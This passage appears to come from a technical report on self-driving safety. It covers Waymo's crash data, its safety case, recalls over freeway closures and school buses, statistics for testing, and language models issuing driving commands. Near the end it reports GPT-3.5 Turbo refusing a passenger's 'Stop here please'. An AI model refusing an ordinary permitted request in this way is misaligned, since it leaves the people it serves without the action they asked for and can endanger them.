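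Waymo does not list deaths separately and says it has too few miles to test them statistically. It counts them together with serious injuries, partly because a category for serious injuries alone could make a system look safer than it is if its worst crashes all killed someone. The combined figure of three crashes instead of 58 makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove it, since most fatal crashes would have caused a serious injury at a slightly lower speed. A weakness that causes one crash in 500 million miles and kills several people would not appear in this record. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised the rarity of catastrophic crashes as a limit of the data.

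Waymo has also used simulation, reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing each driver with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Obeying traffic lights and being sober would be enough to avoid many of the crashes in the first group, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The scenarios also come from human errors, so they cannot include a mistake that only a machine would make.

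A low average injury rate also may not reveal a specific defect. Waymo issued safety recalls in 2026 even though its injury rate was far below that of human drivers.

### The safety case behind the releases

Before each release, Waymo decides whether the new software version meets the goal of "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses crash statistics to check that decision later, because they become available only after the software has shared the road with people. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses the ISO 26262 definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. The definition contains no number, so a company has to set measurable acceptance criteria.

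The framework sorts hazards into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from how engineers built the vehicle, such as a blind spot between two sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing a cyclist too closely.
- In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo classifies each criterion by five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, which ability the criterion tests, whether the system is working normally, and whether the criterion applies to single events or overall rates. This makes gaps in coverage visible. For example, one set of tests compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human in dangerous situations created by another road user. These tests don't cover dangers the car creates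 itself or driving with a failed sensor, so other criteria have to.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria for a release. They include cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car stops where it blocks others. One criterion uses real and simulated collisions and near misses to predict the crash rate per million miles at each level of severity, then compares it with that of human drivers. Another measures how often testers still discover new scenarios that could cause severe injuries. This is a sensible indicator for the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448, because a falling rate suggests that fewer remain.

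The expert responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve it. The board also sets how quickly the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how those miles are split between cities. A mileage limit caps the expected harm if the prediction is wrong. Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results, and none of them has formal priority, although single events have blocked releases.

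The argument is written in tables of ordinary text instead of diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The tables list each argument and its evidence, with one column for limitations and another for counter-arguments. Authors have to name alternatives to their approach and explain why they rejected them, which is meant to reduce the temptation to collect only favourable evidence.

An entry in Waymo's template can usefully explain a choice of method, such as why Waymo compares its cars with all drivers and not only with sober ones (nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover). But an objection such as "the San Francisco benchmark is too high" challenges the claim itself. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a format in which developers must either answer each such objection, called a defeater, or explicitly accept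 it as a remaining risk. Waymo's template leaves room for defeaters but does not clearly require them.

Outsiders cannot check Waymo's safety case because the company has published the framework but not the completed case. Its paper on the twelve criteria gives no targets, and the company argues that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) also notes that companies have reached no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Both points are fair, but SMIRK's developers published their thresholds and test results, which let readers find that the system did not meet one requirement. Waymo has to rely mostly on its crash record to convince the public.

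### New software and new cities

Waymo's crash record partly reflects out-of-date software, because the company pools the miles from all its releases. A retrained network can lose an ability that the old one had. Waymo replies that pooling is normal in safety research, that most of the miles are recent, and that every release has to pass the twelve criteria.

The second of these replies is easy to check. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so about 100 million miles, or 37% of the total, were driven in the first half of 2026. In the nearly 17 million miles this gives per month, human drivers would have about 3.5 crashes with a serious injury or death. If a new release completes its first month with none, that month alone is enough to claim with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is lower than that of human drivers. A month is far too short to support the same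 claim about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.2 over that distance.

Waymo's fleet is now large enough to test each major software release for serious injuries, if the release stays in use for a month and reaches most of the cars. But that evidence comes only after the cars have driven on public roads with the release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road testing of its own, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

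New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo's injury rates are alike in five quite different places, which is encouraging for a sixth like them. But none of the five has much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so it would be a mistake to apply the 82% to a winter in Minneapolis or to traffic at 110 km/h. Results from small samples are also unstable. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more police-reportable crashes than with human drivers, based on few miles, while Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes. Limiting the mileage in a new city until it has its own record is sensible, and Waymo's release process allows for this.

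### Whether to trust the company's own data

Waymo employees wrote the main studies, and the company has an interest in the result. But Waymo cannot freely choose which crashes to count, because a federal order requires it to report every crash with an injury or a deployed airbag, and NHTSA can investigate if reports are missing. Waymo publishes the identification number of each report it uses, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

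Mileage is the weaker of the two inputs to the crash rate, because Waymo supplies it voluntarily and no other robotaxi company does. The IIHS study also relied on Waymo's mileage, so its analysis was independent but not all of its data was. Still, a mileage error would have to be very large to erase the difference between Waymo's injury rate and the human rate. The two would be equal only if Waymo's cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million.

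Other figures also depend on judgement. IIHS had to rely on short descriptions when it estimated that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined, from several companies, were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Waymo counts a serious injury only if the police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it has no police report by publication. Only three cases are confirmed, and if late reports confirmed six more, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 84%.

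IIHS considers the results encouraging but thinks the federal data system is too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Mandatory mileage reports would be an easy improvement.

### Using what engineers already know

The formula for n assumes no knowledge of the car before the test, but developers have some from simulation, track tests and checks on the simpler parts of the system. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with road data. The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results.

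The danger lies in choosing the prior. Few engineers could defend a complete curve of probabilities for a death rate, and with rare events, an arbitrary curve can decide the outcome. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply to automated vehicles, asks for much less. Engineers state only that they are confident to a degree θ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If the fleet then drives n miles without a death, the probability that its true rate is below the required limit p is at least

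θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be one hundredth of that. The distance without a death that brings the probability to 95% then depends on how confident the engineers were at the start:

| Confidence θ before the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

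With 90% prior confidence, the fleet needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The required mileage depends much less on how ambitious the goal ε is than on the prior confidence. A less ambitious ε of one fifth of the human rate raises the requirement from 69 to 86 million miles.

The last row shows a weakness of the method, which is that an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no test. The grounds for θ therefore need at least as much scrutiny as the mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on safety subsystems that stop the car and may need no learned components, in which case conventional verification works for them. For the learned parts, Dong and colleagues suggest using their reliability estimates. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, would use evidence from every stage of a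 network's development, but they leave open how to turn much of it into a number. Waymo's injury record could also support a high θ for deaths, as long as the assessor does not count the same miles again as the test.

With the priors considered here, the conservative method reduces the miles a fleet must drive only if the fleet has caused no deaths. After one death, the least favourable prior is one in which a good system would be almost perfect, with perhaps one death in 10¹⁵ miles from something like a burst tyre. The death is therefore strong evidence that the system is not a good one. With θ at 90%, the fleet would need about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the classical formula. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) finds the same effect after 43 deaths, when the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles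 as the alternatives.

The basic method also assumes that the software and roads do not change during the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend it to updates and new environments, but engineers then have to state and justify how the old and new failure rates are related.

### Redundancy and failures with a common cause

Redundancy reduces the distance in another way, by dividing one very demanding claim into several easier ones. In a two-out-of-three design, such as BMW's, three channels each work out what the car should do, and the car follows any two that agree. It fails only if at least two channels fail on the same occasion. If each channel fails with probability q = 1/10,000 and the failures are independent, the probability is

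3q² − 2q³ ≈ 3 in 100 million

This would greatly reduce the testing needed. Engineers would need about 100 million test situations without a failure to show a failure rate of 3 in 100 million directly, at 95% confidence, but only 30,000 to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single channel.

The calculation underestimates the failure rate if the channels share a weakness. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables all three. The probability of a common failure is then 1% of 1/10,000, or 1 in a million. Independent failures add very little to that, so the car fails over 30 times as often as the simple calculation predicts. If each channel becomes ten times as reliable and the common share stays at 1%, the whole system becomes only about ten times as reliable, rather than the 100 times expected if the channels failed independently.

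Learned components make common causes of failure hard to rule out. Networks from three teams may all have been trained on images with too few people in work clothes, and low sun can blind every camera on the car at once. Zhao, Banks and colleagues point out that an input that is difficult for one channel of a redundant pair is likely to make both fail, and that deriving the reliability each channel needs is still an open problem. Channels that use different physical principles, such as a camera and a lidar, protect better than three networks that process the same images, but they can still share a map, a power supply or a mistaken specification.

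The common share would have to fall to about 0.03% before independent failures mattered as much as common ones. Testing the channels separately cannot establish that figure, because it does not show which failures coincide. Engineers can test all three channels together, but confirming a rate of even 1 common failure in a million situations takes about 3 million situations, as many as they would need to test the whole system for that rate without knowing anything about its channels.

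## Waymo's robotaxis in closed freeway lanes and at school buses

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and an injury rate hardly reflects mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone. In 2025 and 2026, the company's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses. Waymo updated the whole fleet after each problem appeared, but each time some cars made the same kind of mistake again. Its recall filings, which describe each defect to NHTSA, show what the company thought it had corrected.

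### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026, a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned work zone. Five more did so on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger who rode through a work zone that month told CBS News that the car sped up and police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

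The filing published by NHTSA gives the cause as the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" not recognising the work zone. These are different weaknesses, and the filing does not specify how much each contributed.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human. A software update helped the cars recognize work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

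### Eleven more incidents and the California order

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises a later filing, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November.

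The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a "traffic break" on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars do this by zigzagging slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other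 road situations. Because California requires a permit for driverless operation, the DMV could act without waiting for a federal recall.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars, its entire driverless fleet according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It had no final remedy ready, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

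Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, as The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It also called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The lack of injuries is only weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each of the eleven incidents had the same independent chance of causing harm, that chance could be as high as 24% and all eleven would still be harmless 5% of the time. It is also doubtful that the incidents were isolated, since the cars share software and seven of them made the mistake on a single day in May.

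### How a new prediction method sent cars past school buses

The school-bus problem began with an update. Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars also had a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the two came into conflict:

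1. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
2. A car slowed or stopped for a school bus, as it should.
3. Because of the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

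The feature was in earlier releases but had not caused this behaviour. Waymo identified its first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and installed a correction in 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 police citations to the defect.

Other reports suggest that this was only one of the causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases reported by the city's schools since May 2025. If any happened before the August release, as that date suggests, the new prediction method cannot have caused it. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo* reports that school district police in Austin had cited Waymo 20 times by early December. At least eight of those citations must therefore be for incidents that Waymo had not linked to the defect.

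### After the school-bus update

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its fleet, one of its cars passed an Austin school bus while students were boarding. The bus had been flashing its lights for almost a minute. The district's police chief concluded that the update had not solved the problem and said Waymo had refused repeated requests to stop operating. Waymo told FOX Business that its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

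NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case from 12 January 2026 that shows a different weakness. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding. The software had stopped the car correctly and sent the right question. Because a wrong "yes" would only have caused a short wait, a safer design would probably require stronger evidence for driving on than for waiting, such as agreement between two employees.

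Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, which lends some support to Waymo's claim about human performance. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board had also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. But whether the correction worked depends on how often the updated cars still pass a bus compared with how often they did before, not on whether they beat a poor human average.

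Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents reported to its investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

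Waymo and NHTSA also defined the problem differently. Waymo's update addressed cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's request for information covered any car that passed a bus while the stop arm was out, or while the bus was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing. An update could stop cars from driving on too early and still leave many of the passes NHTSA asked about.

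### An officer hidden by traffic

On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed a second recall of the same 4,488 cars, concerning police who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May 2026, an officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

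The car had recognised and obeyed the signal, but an order to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. It is unclear whether Waymo's software discarded the order or gave it less weight. Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

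### Where the arguments failed

The table separates the causes that Waymo or investigators have given from what they imply for a dependability argument. The last column is inference.

| Case | Stated cause | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise the closure signs | The car recognises a closed road |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the work zone, or both | Either that claim or the claim that the car ranks hazards correctly |
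| School buses, autumn 2025 | Software wrongly concluded that the car was blocking a priority vehicle | The car ranks a stop arm above keeping out of the way |
| School bus, January 2026 | Remote employee gave a wrong answer | Human help resolves the software's doubts |
| Officer at intersection, May 2026 | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | An instruction stays in force until someone lifts it |
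| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Waymo has mentioned only unusual circumstances | The June update and the new operating procedures keep cars out |

*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reports that NHTSA had already noted trouble when cars entered work zones, in an earlier investigation opened in May 2024. Under ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario, although many of its variations were probably still unknown.

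Another claim at issue in the freeway cases is that a Level 4 car can detect when it has left its operational design domain. If a closed lane lies outside that domain, the car has to recognise the closure to detect that it has left. A single perception failure can therefore put the car in the lane and also prevent it from detecting that it is outside its domain. The June remedy has the same weakness, because the car slows down and responds better to emergency vehicles only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone".

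A list of planned closures is a better safeguard because it does not depend on the car's cameras. It could have covered the Phoenix work zones, which were planned in advance, but it would not include a traffic break that police start without notice.

A fallback can fail in the same way. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, so it began its usual fallback of pulling over out of traffic and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, just as making way for a bus is usually polite. But in both cases the car moved because its software had misjudged the situation, and staying where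 it was would have been safer.

### Correcting a learned component

Waymo does not say in its filings which of the faulty functions were learned. Recognising work zones and predicting what other road users will do are typical tasks for a learned component, so it is reasonable to assume that at least parts of these functions were learned.

A programmer can correct a wrong speed limit for a ramp and test every part of the program that uses it. When a neural network misses work zones, its developers have no such number to correct. They have to retrain it with more scenes of cones and closure signs, and the new version may do worse on something they didn't mean to change.

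Developers look for such damage with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version. Comparing only the total number of failures can miss it. Suppose the old network fails in 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails in 60, including 20 that the old network handled correctly. The update has then repaired 60 scenes and broken 20. The developers need to examine those 20 individually, because they might all show the same thing, such as a worker holding a stop sign.

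Testing the component alone is not enough either. The August 2025 prediction method may well have been more accurate on average than the old one, but the dangerous behaviour appeared only when its output reached an older feature that had worked acceptably until then. To catch this behaviour, a regression test would have had to run the whole system through encounters with stopped school buses and check whether the car stayed where it was.

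The November 2025 correction seems to have left the prediction method in place. According to NHTSA, the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of a bus's way over staying stopped when the bus's signals are active. This is probably more robust than retraining, because the car should wait even when it wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus. But the rule works only if the system has correctly determined that the signals are active, and the car in Austin requested that information in January.

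The hardest part of fixing such a fault is covering similar cases. A closure may consist of cones, barrels, a truck with a flashing arrow or a line of patrol cars, at night or in rain, with old lane markings still visible. Developers can add every known incident to the training data and still not know how far the network generalises from them. *Maintainability*, one of the dependability attributes, is therefore harder to demonstrate for a learned component than for ordinary code, even though the manufacturer can update every car within days.

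### What would show that an update works

The simplest test is to replay the recorded incidents with the new software. If the update fails, it hasn't fixed the problem. Passing is only weak evidence that it will work in other situations, because the developers knew these scenes when they wrote it. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had the same limitation. A stronger test uses closures that the developers have never seen.

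If the California DMV wanted to be 95% confident that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If those cars passed 30 different closures a night, they would need 100 nights. The closures have to be different because 100 cars passing the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one. The specialists must also wait to take over until it is clear whether the car will enter the closure, or developers must simulate what it would have done.

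Even a long quiet period on the road can mislead. The spring entries fell on three dates, with an average gap of 18.5 days. Suppose that no car entered a closed lane in the 98 days from 25 June to 30 September. If the update had changed nothing and entries had continued at the same average rate, the chance of so long a gap would have been

e^(−98/18.5) ≈ 0.5%

Engineers would have had good reason to believe the update worked, and it may have worked for closures like those in the spring. But the calculation assumes that the cars keep meeting the same kinds of closure. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and road crews set up new work zones all the time. A company arguing that a remedy works should therefore state which kinds of closure its evidence covers, and renew the argument when its cars start driving somewhere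 new.

### Why restricting the cars is faster

| Problem | Event | Restriction on driving | Software correction in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | In development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Freeway work zones | 18 May 2026 | Next day | After 42 days |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | After 56 days |
| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | After 182 days |
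| Closed freeway lanes | 9 November 2026 | After two days, by state order | None by the end of November |

Waymo can impose a restriction quickly because its engineers do not first have to find out whether a car failed to see the cones or ranked them too low. They need only evidence that the cars stay off freeways, and an ordinary program can ensure this with a map. Waymo also owns its cars, so it can change the limits for all of them without asking customers to install anything.

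Keeping the cars off freeways, however, makes passengers' trips longer. It also does not necessarily reduce the overall risk, because the cars spend more time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

It also works less well when its boundary is hard to identify. Flooded streets are harder to identify than freeways because a map doesn't show in advance which streets a storm will flood. In the first row of the table, a car drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. FOX Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on the same day. In May, according to CBS News, it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

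School buses can stop on almost any street, but they follow routes and timetables that a school district could share. Until it had evidence that its software fix worked, Waymo could have kept its cars off those routes during the hours when children board and leave the buses.

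## Language models and end-to-end models that steer a car

Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to a new prediction method because prediction was separate enough from the car's other functions to examine. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that learns to turn sensor data into driving actions, so it may have no separate prediction function to examine. Some of these models also take instructions in ordinary language or explain their driving in words.

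### From separate modules to one network

In a modular system, developers can test perception, prediction and planning separately, and they decide what information passes from one to the next, such as a list of objects. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on the use of language in driving models, describes how the field moved from such systems to models that map sensor data directly to driving actions.

Most end-to-end models learn by imitation. Developers show the network recordings of human driving, and training adjusts every layer, including those nearest the camera, to reduce the difference between the path the network proposes and the one the driver took. The network can therefore learn to use a detail such as which way a pedestrian is looking, even if no engineer thought to add it to the list of objects.

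A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adds language, so it can follow an instruction such as "change lanes", describe the scene or explain a manoeuvre. These models are large. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 34 billion parameters, about 4,500 times as many as SMIRK's pedestrian detector. According to *AutoE2E* (2026), because cars have limited computing power, developers almost always use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that NVIDIA shrinks Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for use in vehicles. Tests of the large model are therefore evidence about a different network from the one that drives the car.

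### Which companies use them on public roads

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla's FSD already does this in customers' cars while a driver supervises.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG introduced its VLA 2.0 model in March 2026 (XPENG, *AI Transforms the World*, 2026) and began the full rollout on 22 September (Gasgoo, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup*, 2026). It has tested the model in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July (凤凰网, *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展*, 2026) and plans the first deliveries worldwide for early 2027. Although VLA stands for "vision-language-action", XPENG (2026) says it removed the "language translation" step, so that driving commands come directly from images. This probably saves time, but it also removes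 text that engineers could have read.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the hybrid system the company uses. One part quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around. A decoder uses both parts to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Waymo can train the whole chain end to end, but the model also outputs objects and road features that other software can check.

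### What the argument loses

SMIRK's developers could set a minimum detection rate because their detector draws a box around each pedestrian. A pure end-to-end model draws no boxes, so engineers can set requirements only for the driving itself, for instance that the car stops in time. To claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, they must test the whole system in about 30,000 encounters without a failure. They cannot reduce that number by arguing, as Salay and colleagues did for their lidar detector, that tracking software compensates for a few missed frames.

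End-to-end models also make errors harder to attribute. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could follow how Uber's software classified Herzberg at each moment. With an end-to-end model, investigators might have had only the sensor data and the path the network output. They could have seen that the path did not include braking, but not whether the network had failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop, or given her too little weight. Each of these errors would call for a different correction, and the developers would not know which one to make.

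### The developers' case

Developers accept these losses because they expect a single network to handle rare situations better. Teslarati reports an example from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work: animals on the road may intend to cross or to stay where they are. A programmer would struggle to write rules for that. Waymo criticises pure end-to-end systems, but it has also largely given up the older design. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a system of many specialised modules unmaintainable at scale.

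Imitation alone is a poor way to learn about rare situations, because recordings of human driving contain few of them. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) describes a planner that instead practises in simulated traffic built from real driving logs. On three sets of test scenes, one selected for difficulty, it scored higher than a replay of the human drivers' actions. The planner had privileged information about the scene, so the result is evidence about choosing actions, not about perceiving the road. A second model, which uses only cameras, learned from the planner and achieved leading scores on other simulated tests.

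Open-loop tests can miss failures that closed-loop tests catch. In an open-loop test, the network receives a recording of a drive, and testers compare its proposed path with the human driver's. If the drivers continue what they were doing in 99 of 100 recorded moments, a network that always continues would agree with them 99% of the time but never brake for anyone. Researchers call this the copycat problem. In a closed-loop test, the network's actions change what happens next, so a failure to brake ends in a simulated crash. When NVIDIA ran Alpamayo 2 Super through 913 closed-loop scenes, it found collisions and close encounters that its open-loop measures had missed.

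KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) suggests that a driving model can get good results without language. Its camera-only model has 68 million parameters and took less than a day to train on eight processors. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, it scored higher than the company's Alpamayo 1, a reasoning model with about 10 billion parameters.

There is much less evidence from the road. In its first report on VLA 2.0, XPENG highlights how often owners use the system and how much sooner customers order a car after a test drive, but neither is evidence of safety. Waymo has the best crash record, but its system is a hybrid with a separate safety check. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion and gave no test results to support it. It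 is plausible that end-to-end models handle rare situations better, but the evidence so far comes mostly from simulations.

### Thirty spoken commands

A language model that was not trained to drive can also steer a car by converting a passenger's request into a vehicle command. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Feakins and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tests this with Talk2Drive, an open-source program. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the request, a language model interprets it, and the program runs a matching script that would move the vehicle.

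The team spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four language models. Ten were about a highway, ten about an intersection and ten about a car park. The distances in the table are calculated from the delays.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h during the mean delay | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m | 17 of 30 |
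| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 43 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 51 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 243 m | 19 of 30 |

A faster language model would solve only part of the problem, because Whisper alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 to 23 metres in that time. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion seems too broad, since they completed the test with only one such model and abandoned another because it was too slow.

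The last column counts matches with the keyword rule, not correct responses. The rule turned "Please speed up" into a lane change to the left, and all four models scored a match by doing the same. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rule changed lanes to the right, while GPT-5.2 adjusted its speed, which may well have been safer but counted as a mismatch. With only 30 commands, the difference between 17 and 21 matches could be due to chance.

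Whisper got between 9% and 17% of the words wrong on average, depending on the run. In the run with GPT-5.2, it transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" as a sentence in Welsh. That was probably the worst case in the data, with an error rate of 112.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words also count as errors. GPT-5.2 still chose the expected action. But when the request was "Slow down and move to the right lane", Whisper gave an empty text to Claude Opus 4.5, which chose a lane change to the left. A conventional program could easily have prevented this by rejecting the empty text.

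The most serious result came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which responded to "Stop here please" by writing that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. With one refusal in 30 commands, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, but one case is enough to show that such failures are possible, which was the team's aim.

Developers have since replaced all of these models with newer ones. In October 2026, Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* described a test in which four more recent general-purpose models steered a real Toyota Corolla around cones in an empty car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course. On its first attempt it had gone too fast on a straight and steered too late, so on the second it drove more slowly and turned earlier. It covered 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds and checked the scene every five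 or six seconds, whereas the driving software that came with the test equipment is designed to check it 20 times a second. GPT-6 Astra could correct its own strategy, but it was still much too slow for traffic.

Waymo avoids this problem by not letting its language model control the car directly, because the company considers such models too slow and too weak at judging space. The fast part of the system reacts when someone steps out from behind a parked car, and the language model adds hints about the scene. A dependability argument can then ignore the language model's delay for sudden hazards, but it still has to cover cases such as the burning vehicle, where the fast part may classify the road as clear until the hint arrives.

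### Upstream and downstream assurance

A car that refuses to stop lacks value alignment, which under ISO/PAS 8800 includes matching "the expected human intent of the system". Its model may still be doing what its developer intended. Chatbot developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have applied that training where it was not appropriate.

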